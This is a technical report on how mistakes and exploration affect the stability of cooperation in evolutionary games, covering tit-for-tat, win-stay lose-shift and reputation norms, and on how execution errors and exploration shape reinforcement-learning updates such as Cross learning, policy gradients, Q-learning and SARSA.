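*Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* reports a model in which trembles (mistakes) make some conditionally cooperative strategies asymptotically stable, but only if the benefit of cooperation is neither too low nor too high relative to its cost.

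### How strong the restored stability is

The stability that mistakes provide can be very weak. Suppose everyone intends to defect in every round but cooperates by mistake with a small probability ε. In a very long game, a tit-for-tat player earns about ε less per round against these defectors than they earn against each other, because it answers each accidental cooperation by cooperating. But two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 per round with each other, while a defector earns about 1 against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat has the advantage once its share of the population exceeds roughly 0.8ε, or about 0.8 per cent if players make mistakes 1 per cent of the time.

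This helps explain a result that at first puzzled Boerlijst and colleagues. In their simulations, other strategies soon replaced constant defection, although it is formally an ESS. Players made a mistake once in a thousand moves, and each new strategy started with a 0.11 per cent share of the population. With the payoffs in one set of these simulations, tit-for-tat needs a share of only about 0.07 per cent to invade. Similarly, the protected strategy in Heller's counterexample could withstand only mutants that were rarer than the mistakes.

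Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin argued in 1990 that any stable pure strategy in this game must achieve nearly full cooperation if players care only about their average payoff in an endless game, mistakes are vanishingly rare and strategies have limited complexity. In their argument, a mutant can invade a population that cooperates less than it could. The mutant imitates the residents until mistakes have led to the history with the worst prospects, then signals with an unexpected move. If the partner gives the same signal, the two cooperate from then on. Otherwise the mutant goes back to playing like a resident.

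A single odd move doesn't affect the average payoff over infinitely many rounds, and the residents can't make the mutant's prospects any worse. Mutants therefore do as well against residents as residents do, and better against each other. Mistakes matter because they lead players to a point where mutants can signal without lowering their payoff.

Boyd's finding that constant defection can be stable doesn't contradict this, because signalling lowers a mutant's score against defectors if the game will eventually end. Suppose it lasts 100 rounds on average and a mutant signals by cooperating in the first round. If errors are negligible, the mutant scores 1 point less against a constant defector than another defector would. When two mutants meet, each earns 196 points more than a defector would earn against one of them. Constant defection can therefore resist these mutants only while they make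 up less than about half a per cent of the population.

### When win-stay lose-shift resists defectors

Against a player who always defects, win-stay lose-shift cooperates every other round. When it cooperates, it gets the lowest payoff and switches to defection. When it defects, it gets the second-lowest payoff and switches back. In a donation game, the defector therefore receives b in half the rounds and nothing in the others, or b/2 on average. Two win-stay lose-shift players earn b − c each if errors are rare. They do better than the defector if b − c > b/2, which means b > 2c.

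If the game may end, the condition becomes b/c > 1 + 1/w, because the defector collects b in the first round. At w = 0.9, the benefit must exceed 2.11 times the cost. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the general form of this condition also protects win-stay lose-shift against every other strategy, provided errors are rare enough.

With the classic payoffs, a constant defector playing against win-stay lose-shift alternates between 5 and 1, averaging 3, the same as each of two cooperators. For any w below 1, the defector earns more than a cooperator because it receives the 5 first, so win-stay lose-shift is not an ESS.

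Win-stay lose-shift has an advantage over generous tit-for-tat because it exploits unconditional cooperators. When a win-stay lose-shift player defects against one by mistake, the defection earns 5, so the player keeps defecting until another mistake occurs. In a very long game, the cooperator is exploited half the time and averages 1.5 per round, while the residents average 3. This keeps unconditional cooperators, whom defectors could easily exploit, out of the population.

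Without mistakes, no one would discover that unconditional cooperators can be exploited, so they would earn 3 like everyone else. They could then become common through random drift, which would leave the population open to defectors. Errors therefore help protect cooperation in this case.

### Nowak and Sigmund's simulations

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund used a computer to study how such strategies evolve. Their 1992 simulation, which Brembs describes, used infinitely long games and strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move. Each strategy consisted of two probabilities of cooperating, one for when the opponent had just cooperated and one for when it had just defected. Nowak and Sigmund drew 99 strategies at random, added one close to tit-for-tat, and gave each 1 per cent of the population. In every generation, strategies grew in proportion to their payoffs.

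Strategies close to constant defection spread first, by exploiting those that cooperated too readily. As the exploited strategies disappeared, the defectors mostly met each other and earned little. The tit-for-tat-like strategy then took over, until one close to generous tit-for-tat replaced it.

The payoffs show why tit-for-tat had to come before generous tit-for-tat. In a very long game with rare errors, generous tit-for-tat does better than constant defection only if it makes up more than a third of the population, because it keeps forgiving the defectors. Tit-for-tat needs a share of less than 1 per cent. But once tit-for-tat is common, its players average 2.25 per round with each other, while a generous newcomer earns almost 3 against them.

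In 1993, Nowak and Sigmund let strategies depend on both players' last moves, giving each strategy four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. They ran 40 simulations that began with players who cooperated at random, and introduced a new random strategy about once every 100 generations. Periods of stability alternated with sudden changes. More than 80 per cent of the simulations ended with a strategy close to win-stay lose-shift. In one simulation, such a strategy took over after periods of constant defection, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and defection again, and lasted until the simulation ended at 10 million generations.

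Nowak and Sigmund used the classic payoffs, under which exact win-stay lose-shift is not stable. The strategies that evolved avoided this problem by sometimes defecting again after mutual defection. In the simulation just described, the successful strategy cooperated in that situation only 94.6 per cent of the time. A constant defector averages about 2.94 against this strategy, while two players using it average about 2.99 with each other.

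Boerlijst and colleagues later allowed strategies to depend on players' standing. They ran 100 simulations that began with constant defection, using a payoff of 5.5 for a player who defects against a cooperator. Contrite tit-for-tat or a similar strategy won 79 times, and another strategy based on standing won the other 21. When they lowered this payoff to 3.5, contrite strategies won 71 times and strategies close to win-stay lose-shift won 20. The remaining 9 simulations ended with a strategy under which players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

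### Why the results disagree

#### The strategies available

The range of strategies can determine whether cooperation survives errors. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, modelled players on a network who usually copy their more successful neighbours. Sun and colleagues calculated how large b/c must be for cooperation to occur more than half the time, assuming weak selection and very rare mutation.

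On a network where a one-off game requires a ratio of 10, endless repetition without errors lowers the required ratio to 3.4 if players use deterministic strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move. The ratio falls to about 1.9 if they use deterministic memory-one strategies, which respond to both players' last moves. But with any error at all, the required ratio for the simpler strategies returns to 10.

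Tit-for-tat causes this sudden change. The simpler set includes tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating and others who start by defecting. Without errors, the first type always cooperates with its own kind and the second never does, so selection can favour the cooperative type. With errors, both types end up cooperating half the time. Memory-one strategies include win-stay lose-shift, which recovers from errors, and in this set repetition still helps cooperation somewhat while errors are rare. At higher error rates, repetition makes cooperation harder than in a one-off game.

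Sun and colleagues also found that the benefit declines gradually if strategies can be random. This fits Nowak and Sigmund's first simulation, in which players also responded only to the opponent's last move but could sometimes forgive.

Which strategies are stable also depends on whether players move simultaneously or take turns. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* compares the two cases. When players take turns and make errors, no cooperative memory-one strategy is evolutionarily stable. Win-stay lose-shift no longer recovers from a mistake, because the players never respond to the same pair of moves. After one mistaken defection, each player settles into cooperating once every three turns.

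#### The size of the errors

Proofs of stability usually require errors to be sufficiently rare. How rare depends on how much a stable strategy can forgive. In the donation game, where cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, generous tit-for-tat can forgive at most a fraction 1 − c/b of defections. If it forgives with probability f and mistakenly defects with probability ε after the opponent cooperates, two players using it cooperate a fraction f/(f + ε) of the time. When c is 95 per cent of b, f can be at most 0.05. At that limit, the players cooperate 99.8 per cent of the time if the error rate is one in 10,000, but only 83 per cent of the time if it is one in 100.

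Simulations show a similar loss. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026), populations of 1,000 or more reach almost the highest possible payoff in a wide range of games. When every strategy has a minimum error rate of one in 10,000, they sustain high levels of cooperation in donation games even when the cost is 99.7 per cent of the benefit. But when the minimum rises to about one in 100, payoffs fall in some games, especially prisoner's dilemmas.

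Nowak and Sigmund found a similar effect in another 1993 model, with 16 deterministic memory-one strategies. With small errors, the population could cycle chaotically between cooperation and defection. With larger errors, the cycles ended and defectors dominated.

#### How new strategies arise

Simulations also differ in how often mutation introduces new strategies. With a benefit of 1, *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* finds play resembling win-stay lose-shift when cooperation costs 0.2 and mostly defection when it costs 0.6. The b > 2c threshold lies between these costs, at c = 0.5. Nowak finds cooperation at much higher costs because his populations are large and mutation is frequent.

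When mutation is frequent, the reciprocators needed to displace defectors soon appear. With a cost of 0.95 and a benefit of 1, populations stay in a defecting state for around 100,000 generations if mutation is rare, but for only a few hundred at a mutation rate of 0.5 per cent. A moderate mutation rate can also make cooperation last longer in large populations. Cooperation usually collapses because reciprocators drift towards being too lenient, and the variety that mutation adds slows this drift. In a population of 100, however, the same mutation rate only shortens the cooperative periods.

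Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak had already reported a positive effect of mutation in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), but they studied populations of at most 200. In Nowak's simulations with strategies that remember two rounds, at a cost of about 0.95, populations of 100 reach 54 per cent of the maximum payoff and populations of 1,000 reach 97 per cent.

The results also depend on the kind of mutation. Nowak's mutants often have probabilities close to 0 or 1, where the most effective strategies lie. When he drew all probabilities uniformly instead, many games did not reach high payoffs. García and Traulsen, whom he cites, found less cooperation when mutations changed individual responses than when they replaced the whole strategy. A simulation may therefore end in defection because mutation rarely produced a good cooperative strategy, even if such a strategy would have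 been stable.

### Cooperation based on reputation

Players who seldom meet the same partner twice can still respond to mistakes if they know each other's reputations. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* gives precise conditions for reputation-based cooperation at any error rate. In its model, everyone agrees on who is good and who is bad, and players are paired at random for a donation game in which only one of them, the donor, can help.

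The conditions are simplest for Stern Judging, the norm from the first section, and for Simple Standing, which differs only in that it also approves of helping bad recipients. Suppose observers assign the wrong reputation with probability a and mistake a defection for cooperation with probability d, while donors who intend to help fail with probability μₑ. Cooperation under either norm is then evolutionarily stable if

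b/c > 1/[(1 − 2a)(1 − μₑ)(1 − d)].

Without errors, a good reputation is worth b, because a player is a recipient once, on average, before its next turn as donor gives it a new reputation. Execution errors reduce the cost of intending to help and the value of other players' help by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. But a failed attempt to help looks like a refusal and can damage the donor's reputation, which leaves the factor 1 − μₑ in the formula.

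If all three error rates are 5 per cent, the benefit must be at least 1.23 times the cost, and at 10 per cent it must be at least 1.54 times the cost. The requirement therefore rises smoothly from 1, without the sudden loss that tit-for-tat suffers in very long games. Constant defection remains stable at every error rate, so the formula doesn't show that a population of defectors would start to cooperate.

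The two norms have the same threshold, but players who deviate lose more on average under Stern Judging. That may be why Stern Judging often does better in evolutionary simulations. Under another norm, Staying, a bad donor who meets a bad recipient stays bad. Staying is stable over the widest range of error rates among the eight leading cooperative norms.

These results assume public reputations. If observers disagree about reputations, one player's justified refusal to cooperate can look unjustified to another, much as misperception restarts retaliation between contrite players.

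In groups, errors can have effects that last after the errors become rare. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies three-player games in which members can contribute to a common pool. It identifies 128 especially robust combinations of norm and strategy. In all of them, players contribute if both of the others have good reputations, but a player with a good reputation does not contribute if exactly one of the others has a bad reputation.

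In 12 of these combinations, the same error rates allow two stable outcomes, one where most players have good reputations and one where nearly all have bad ones. If too few players start with good reputations, those with bad ones have little chance to redeem themselves, and cooperation collapses. A period of frequent execution errors can push a population past this tipping point, and cooperation may not return when errors become rare again.

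## How an execution error enters a training update

Evolution changes the share of a population using each strategy through reproduction or imitation, while training changes a policy, the rule that gives a program's probability of taking each action. The results for populations carry over to training only if these probabilities change in the same way as the population shares, which is true of some training methods but not others. The effect of mistakes also depends on whether training credits a payoff to the action the program chose or to the action it carried out.

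### When learning follows the replicator equation

Cross learning is one of the simplest training rules. Payoffs must lie between 0 and 1. After taking action i and receiving payoff u, the learner raises that action's probability, xᵢ, by αu(1 − xᵢ), where α is a small step size, and lowers every other probability xⱼ by αuxⱼ. For example, if a learner takes each of two actions half the time and α is 0.1, a payoff of 0.8 raises the probability of the action it just took from 0.5 to 0.54.

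To find the average change in xᵢ, let rᵢ be the average payoff of action i. The learner takes action i with probability xᵢ and then gains αrᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on average. It takes each other action j with probability xⱼ, and xᵢ then falls by αrⱼxᵢ. Adding these up gives

average change in xᵢ = αxᵢ(rᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼrⱼ),

which is the replicator equation multiplied by α. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that learning of this kind converges to the replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit, and concluded that evolutionary game theory also has a non-biological interpretation.

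The limit requires small steps. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) states that it holds over any fixed stretch of time but not forever. With a fixed step size, luck can move a Cross learner ever closer to always taking one action, so that it hardly ever tries another. Large steps cause further problems. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare three step-by-step models that all have the replicator equation as their limit, and find that the models can behave very differently even in symmetric games with two actions.

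The outcome also depends on whether the players share a policy. If one policy plays against copies of itself, its probabilities follow the single-population equation used so far. Two learners with separate policies follow a pair of linked equations. In the error-free Hawk-Dove game, a shared policy settles at playing Hawk half the time and Dove half the time. With separate policies, any small difference between the learners grows until one always plays Hawk and the other always plays Dove. The examples below use a shared policy unless they mention separate learners.

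Modern programs usually store a number called a logit for each action and choose actions with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power of the logit. This is a softmax policy. Policy gradient methods adjust the logits in the direction that raises the average payoff fastest, but "fastest" depends on how one measures the size of a step. Ordinary gradient ascent measures the change in the logits, while the natural gradient measures the change in the action probabilities. Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026), in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, show that the natural gradient amounts to raising each logit at a rate equal to its action's payoff, and that the probabilities then follow the replicator equation exactly. Ordinary gradient ascent instead gives

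ẋᵢ = xᵢ[xᵢAᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ²Aⱼ],

where Aᵢ is the payoff of action i minus the policy's average payoff.

The extra factor xᵢ slows the learning of rare actions and can reverse it. Suppose a policy takes three actions with probabilities of 60, 5 and 35 per cent, and their payoffs are 10, 12 and 0. Under the replicator equation, the second action's probability grows at a rate of 0.27. Under ordinary gradient ascent, it shrinks at a rate of about 0.008, although the action has the highest payoff, because the first action is far more common and gains probability faster. If payoffs stay fixed, the second action eventually recovers, but in a game the other players' behaviour may have changed by then.

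*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this slows adaptation. A learner plays matching pennies against an opponent that chooses heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner also has a third action, which forfeits the round. With ordinary softmax gradient ascent, the learner's shortfall from the best fixed action grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With Hedge, an algorithm that adds payoffs directly to the logits, the shortfall stays constant. Hennes and colleagues therefore designed a training method that computes the gradient without the softmax step, which brings neural networks closer to the replicator dynamics.

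Ordinary gradient ascent also differs from the replicator equation when two options tie for best. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) study a model that chooses among several fixed policies. They prove that under ordinary gradient ascent, the tied option with more initial weight keeps gaining weight relative to the other. The replicator equation would leave their ratio unchanged.

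The replicator equation and ordinary gradient ascent differ less in games with two actions. The replicator equation gives ẋ₁ = x₁x₂(r₁ − r₂), and gradient ascent multiplies this by 2x₁x₂. Because this factor is always positive, a shared policy moves in the same direction and has the same basins of attraction under both methods. With three or more actions, the basins can differ.

### Crediting the intention

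A learner may choose action i but execute another. For example, a robot on a slippery floor might try to step forward but slide sideways. If its program records only the command, it credits the payoff from the slide to the step forward.

Börgers and Sarin's result doesn't cover execution errors, but they are easy to add. A learner that intends action i earns (QRy)ᵢ on average. Substituting this for rᵢ in the average Cross update gives the replicator equation with R(λ) in place of R, the same equation Kleshnina and colleagues use for populations. The substitution also works for the natural gradient. So a program that credits the intended action learns the way a population with the same errors evolves, as long as its steps are small.

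In the Hawk-Dove game at λ = 0.2, the learner ends up always intending Dove, because fighting pays better than retreating and intending Dove leads to slightly more fighting.

The advantage is so small that chance may decide the outcome. As in a population, intended Hawk takes about 2,300 units of time to fall from 50 to 1 per cent. Cross learning requires payoffs between 0 and 1, so we add 1 to each Hawk-Dove payoff and divide by 3, which makes learning three times slower. With α = 0.001 and one update per round, the learner needs about seven million rounds. If we treat random fluctuations in training as diffusion, the learner has roughly a 5 per cent chance of ending up at Hawk instead, which rises to about 43 per cent with α = 0.01.

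### Crediting the executed action

Other programs credit the payoff to the action that was executed. A robot might read its movements from sensors and update its policy as if it had chosen them. The effect depends on how the program handles the mismatch between the actions it chose and the ones it executed.

The simplest program applies the Cross rule to the executed action. On average, the policy then changes at the rate

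ẋᵢ = yᵢ(Ry)ᵢ − xᵢyᵀRy.

This isn't a replicator equation, because if every action had the same payoff c, the right-hand side would be c(yᵢ − xᵢ), and the policy would move towards the executed mix even though there was nothing to gain. This happens because the Cross rule reinforces whatever action the learner has just taken, including mistakes. With the rescaled Hawk-Dove payoffs and λ = 0.2, the policy settles at about 47 per cent Hawk. The exact figure depends on the constant added to the payoffs and approaches 6/13, or 46 per cent, as the constant grows. Without execution errors, adding a constant would not change the average direction of Cross learning.

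A more careful program keeps a separate average payoff for each executed action and raises each logit at a rate equal to that average. Another way to get the same result is to weight each Cross update by xⱼ/yⱼ, the probability of choosing the executed action divided by the probability of executing it. The policy then follows

ẋᵢ = xᵢ[(Ry)ᵢ − xᵀRy].

This update contains (Ry)ᵢ where the update that credits the intention contains (QRy)ᵢ, so the learner compares the payoffs of fighting and retreating rather than those of intending to fight and intending to retreat. Fighting has the higher payoff at λ = 0.2, so the learner ends up always intending Hawk. It also gets there much faster, going from 50 to 99 per cent Hawk in about 43 units of time. Many policy gradient programs subtract the average payoff from each reward, and one that does so while crediting executed actions also ends up at Hawk.

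| Hawk-Dove at λ = 0.2 | Credits the intention | Credits the executed action, using average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Intends Hawk after training | 0% | 100% |
| Fights while errors continue | 48% | 44% |
| Average payoff while errors continue | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Fights once errors stop | 0% | 100% |
| Average payoff once errors stop | 1 | −1 |

These figures are calculations from the two equations, not experimental results. With errors, as in training, the two policies behave almost alike, and the one that always intends Hawk earns slightly more. Without errors, they behave in opposite ways, and that policy does far worse than the other.

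Crediting executed actions can also make a learner's adjustments counterproductive. At λ = 0, half of all actions are fights when a third of intentions are Hawk. A learner that credits its intentions settles at this mix, but one that credits executed actions moves away from it. If it intends Hawk slightly less than a third of the time, it fights more than half the time, so retreating pays better. It then intends Dove more often, which makes it fight even more, until it always intends Dove and fights 60 per cent of the time.

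None of this happens if the errors are the same for every intention. All the rows of S are then identical and, as an earlier section showed, the equation for crediting the intention is the equation above multiplied by λ. The two kinds of learner reach the same result at different speeds. For errors like these, a designer doesn't need to know which action the program credits, provided the program doesn't copy its own mistakes as the simple Cross learner does.

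### Randomness that belongs to the policy

Many learners also explore by deliberately acting at random. The program selects these exploratory actions, so unlike with a slip, intended and executed play are the same. The program may be set to stop exploring later, and its behaviour will then change.

One common method is Boltzmann Q-learning. The learner keeps an estimate of each action's value and applies the logit rule from the first section to these estimates. A higher τ, or temperature, means more exploration. Garrido-Merchán gives the small-step limit, which in this report's notation for a shared policy is

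ẋᵢ = (xᵢ/τ)[(Rx)ᵢ − xᵀRx] − xᵢ[ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ].

The first term is ordinary selection, and the second pushes the policy towards an even mix. For example, when 20 per cent of play is Hawk and τ = 1, selection raises the share of Hawk at a rate of 0.096 and exploration adds another 0.222. The equation is exact for a version of Q-learning that updates all action values at once, and approximate for ordinary Q-learning, which updates only the value of the action just taken.

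The policy stops changing when the two terms cancel for every action. This happens when xᵢ is proportional to exp((Rx)ᵢ/τ), where the payoffs (Rx)ᵢ themselves depend on the policy x. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced these points, called quantal response equilibria, as a model of people who choose better options more often but not always. As the randomness vanishes, quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria, although not every Nash equilibrium is the limit of one.

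In the Hawk-Dove game, half Hawk and half Dove is a quantal response equilibrium at every temperature, because both actions earn the same against that mix. Exploration of this kind therefore doesn't cause the reversal that execution errors cause at λ = 0.2. But the learner can play the even mix only while it explores. If it switches abruptly to the action with the highest estimated value, it will always fight or never fight, depending on which of two nearly equal estimates is higher.

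An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action at random. If we treat the highest-valued action as the intended one, this has the same form as an execution error with λ = 1 − ε and identical rows in S. In a one-shot game, the learner's own exploration therefore can't change which action looks best, but its partner's exploration can. In tasks with several steps, the learner's own later exploration can also change which action looks best. For example, a robot may learn to keep away from a cliff edge because a later random step could take it over.

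### Exploration and the trembling hand

Garrido-Merchán argues that an ε-greedy learner implicitly targets trembling-hand perfection, Selten's requirement that an equilibrium survive tiny mistakes. He compares Selten's sequence of shrinking trembles to a training schedule that gradually reduces exploration. In his example, the first player chooses a or b, and the second chooses c or d. Each receives 1 unless they play a and d, which gives both nothing. If the second player intends c but plays d one time in a hundred, a earns 0.99 on average, while b earns 1. A learner that explores should therefore move from a to b, and its partner should move from d to c for the same reason.

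The argument works for this game but has limits. Garrido-Merchán calls the link a "structural analogy", his weakest category, which covers resemblances that can fail or that need extra assumptions. He also cites a theorem that when players adjust without using each other's payoffs, no learning rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, so a learner may never reach any equilibrium, perfect or not.

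An equilibrium also counts as perfect if it survives at least one pattern of trembles, whereas an ε-greedy learner always explores uniformly. Hunting stag and hunting hare both survive small trembles, so perfection rules out neither, but a learner that explores 40 per cent of the time may be unable to keep hunting stag.

Garrido-Merchán suggests that Boltzmann exploration targets a stricter concept, Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, because it makes mistakes rarer the more they reduce a player's payoff. The small ultimatum game from the second section is a counterexample. Suppose the responder chooses a plan before seeing the offer and learns the average payoff of each plan. At τ = 0.05, the game has a stable quantal response equilibrium in which the proposer offers High more than 99.99 per cent of the time and the responder would reject about half of all Low offers. Low offers are so rare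 that the two plans earn almost the same, so the responder keeps choosing between them nearly at random. A Low offer earns the proposer only about 1.5 on average, so the proposer keeps offering High.

This equilibrium persists as τ approaches zero, but its limit is not trembling-hand perfect, and therefore not proper, because the responder still uses a weakly dominated plan. Uniform exploration would remove the equilibrium. An ε-greedy proposer keeps making Low offers at a fixed rate, so a responder with accurate estimates learns to accept them. If both players start with a high temperature and reduce it slowly, they also end up with Low offers and acceptance. They stay at High only if they start there with little exploration.

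The result also depends on whether the responder keeps separate values for accepting and rejecting after a Low offer. If it does, it compares 1 for accepting with 0 for rejecting and soon learns to accept, provided enough Low offers arrive. Programs trained on multi-step tasks usually keep separate values for each situation.

### When the errors stop

If training stops when the errors stop, the policy stays as it is. If training continues, the outcome depends on where the intended mix x lies in the error-free game.

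As an earlier section showed, the Hawk-Dove game recovers as long as both actions have some probability. The return is much faster than the original change under the natural gradient, but the extra factor in ordinary softmax gradient ascent makes the return far slower.

| Intended Hawk when errors stop | Time to reach 40%, natural gradient | Time to reach 40%, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4 | 61 |
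| 0.1% | 8.7 | 516 |
| 0.01% | 11 | 5,020 |

In practice, then, a reversible change can outlast the rest of a training run. If the probability of Hawk falls to exactly zero, neither method can bring it back, because the learner never tries it. Some other learning rules can revive an abandoned action. In *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025) developed a training algorithm that follows such rules. In one version, an action gains probability whenever its payoff exceeds the average, even if its probability is zero. In the continuous equation, Hawk would therefore reappear in an all-Dove policy.

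The stag hunt doesn't recover in this way. Suppose a stag hunter gets 4 if the other player also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always pays 3. With uniform errors, the dividing line between the two basins, which the first section gave in terms of the error rate, is an intended stag share of

x* = [3/4 − (1 − λ)/2]/λ.

Without errors, stag hunting lasts only if more than 75 per cent of players intend it. At λ = 0.6, where players execute the wrong action 20 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to about 92 per cent. Below λ = 0.5, stag hunting can't last even if everyone intends it.

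Without errors, a policy that starts above 75 per cent stag converges to stag. At λ = 0.6, a policy that starts at 85 per cent executes stag only 71 per cent of the time, so it starts to shift towards hare. If the learner credits its intended actions, the intended share of stag falls to 75 per cent after about 4.2 units of time. If the errors stop after 4 units, the intended share is still just above 75 per cent and the policy returns to stag. If they stop after 5, the share is about 70 per cent and the policy continues to hare. For a Cross learner with payoffs divided by 4 and α = 0.001, 4.2 units correspond to about 17,000 rounds.

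In general, if learning continues, errors change the eventual outcome only if they move the intended mix into a different basin of attraction of the error-free game. In the Hawk-Dove game, all policies that use both actions share one basin, so errors can't have this effect. The stag hunt has two basins, and errors that are large enough and last long enough can move the policy from one to the other, changing the outcome even if the errors later shrink.

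The rule also covers games with ties. In the Hawk-Dove-Retaliator game, rare mistakes can replace a population of Retaliators with an even mix of Hawks and Doves if the mistakes continue for thousands of units of time. The change is permanent because, even after the mistakes stop, Retaliators earn 0 against this mix while the Hawks and Doves earn 0.5.

A game's basins of attraction depend on the learning rule. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* shows that an arbitrarily small chance of using a different learning rule can lead a population to a different equilibrium. To predict whether the effect of execution errors will last, we therefore need to know how the program learns after the errors stop.

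### Abrupt changes from exploration

Exploration can also move a policy into another basin. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) study two or more separate learners that follow the Boltzmann equation while their exploration rates change. In potential games, which include the stag hunt, a single function reflects every player's incentive to switch. They prove that learning in these games always converges to quantal response equilibria if exploration rates are fixed, but an equilibrium can suddenly disappear as the rates change.

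In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4 and 3, a tiny increase in exploration can end almost all stag hunting. Applying the equation to two learners with the same temperature τ shows that they can settle at 99.2 per cent stag at τ = 0.2, 97.2 per cent at τ = 0.25, and about 92.5 per cent just below τ = 0.279. Just above 0.279, the stag equilibrium no longer exists and the learners fall to about 0.002 per cent stag. This is a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable equilibrium meets an unstable one and both vanish.

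Reducing the temperature again doesn't bring stag hunting back. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that a symmetric game of this type has no symmetric quantal response equilibrium between one half and the dividing line, here three quarters. A higher temperature brings the learners closer to an even split, but they stay below it, so they are still on the hare side of the line when the temperature falls.

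Leonardos and Piliouras simulated a stag hunt with slightly different payoffs, raising exploration from a low level and then reducing it to zero. The learners switched permanently from hunting stag to hunting hare. Enough exploration by just one learner has the same effect, because the other does better hunting hare when its partner acts almost at random.

The surviving equilibrium is the risk-dominant one. In a symmetric game with two actions, this is the equilibrium where both players choose the action that earns more against a partner who chooses at random. Hare earns 3 against such a partner and stag earns 2. The risk-dominant equilibrium may also be better for both players. In another of their games, the learners get 1 each if both choose the first action, 1.5 and 1.8 if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. Temporary exploration moves them permanently to the better outcome.

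Leonardos and Piliouras prove that, for any number M, there is a game in which a period of exploration divides every player's final payoff by at least M, and another in which it multiplies every player's final payoff by at least M. For an example of a large loss, suppose two players who both hunt stag get 100 each, a player who hunts stag alone loses 200, and hunting hare always gives 1. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner does so more than 67 per cent of the time. Heavy exploration pushes stag hunting below that level, so both players end up hunting hare and their final payoff falls from 100 to 1 each.

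The change isn't always permanent. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The quantal response equilibria form a connected surface, and learners can end up at either outcome after exploring. Leonardos and Piliouras changed the result by changing only one learner's exploration schedule. In a game with ten actions per player, however, learners from a hundred different starting points all became nearly random when exploration peaked and then converged to the same outcome, which happened to be the best one.

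Even rare exploration can move learners across a boundary if it never stops. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with log-linear learning, in which one player at a time revises their action using the softmax rule. Two stag hunters get 4 each, a lone stag hunter gets 1, and a hare hunter always gets 3. At a temperature of 0.1, a player switches to hare about once in 22,000 revisions when their partner hunts stag, but switches to stag only about once in 485 million when their partner hunts hare. Over a very long run, both players hunt hare 99.995 per cent of the time, wherever they start. At a temperature of 2, they both hunt hare only 43 per cent of the time and both hunt stag 26 per cent of the time.

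## Training experiments with small reinforcement learners

Most experiments on noisy training involve a single learner in a fixed environment. The learner can adapt to its own mistakes, but no other agent responds to its behaviour, so an action's payoff doesn't depend on how common the action is. These experiments therefore show how errors shape a learner's plan, but not how they shape competition between strategies.

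### Walking beside a cliff

The best-known example comes from Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). An agent crosses a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten squares between the corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each ordinary move. If it steps into the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. The shortest path runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 moves, while a path along the top of the grid takes 17.

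The agent explores by choosing a random direction 10 per cent of the time. It therefore steps off the cliff in 2.5 per cent of its moves from edge squares, and falls at least once in more than a fifth of its crossings along the edge.

Sutton and Barto compare two algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in square s. After each move, both shift this estimate towards the reward r just received plus the value of the next square s′, but they value that square differently:

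- Q-learning uses r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), the value of the best next action;
- SARSA uses r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, random or not.

The discount factor γ, which reduces the weight of later rewards, is 1 in this task.

Q-learning values an edge square ten moves from the goal at −10, as if the agent will make no more errors. SARSA's estimate is about −12.6 because it also includes the 2.5 per cent of cases in which the agent falls, starts again and scores about −113 in total. Over the whole edge, the risk of falling lowers the expected return by roughly 26 points, far more than the four extra moves along the top would.

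With 10 per cent exploration, SARSA learned a safe path through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning learned the path along the edge and earned less during training because it kept falling off. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows that Q-learning still learns the edge path at 30 per cent exploration.

If exploration fades gradually, both algorithms end up with the edge path. Below about 0.75 per cent exploration, the risk of falling lowers the expected reward by less than the two extra moves needed to walk one row higher, so even SARSA switches back to the edge.

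If exploration instead stops abruptly, Q-learning immediately crosses in 13 moves without falling, while SARSA keeps taking its longer path even though the payoffs no longer justify it. Further training normally won't change SARSA's path. Its low estimates for the edge squares formed while it was still exploring, and an agent that no longer explores never visits those squares to correct them.

### Chosen and executed actions

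In *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018) built the two ways of crediting an action into learning programs. Their "expected" version credits the executed action but includes future exploration when it values the next state. Their "surrogate" version credits the chosen action and treats exploration as part of the environment. They prove that both versions favour the same actions if the random behaviour that replaces a chosen action doesn't depend on which action was chosen. The earlier result that shared errors don't change which intention is best therefore extends to tasks with many steps.

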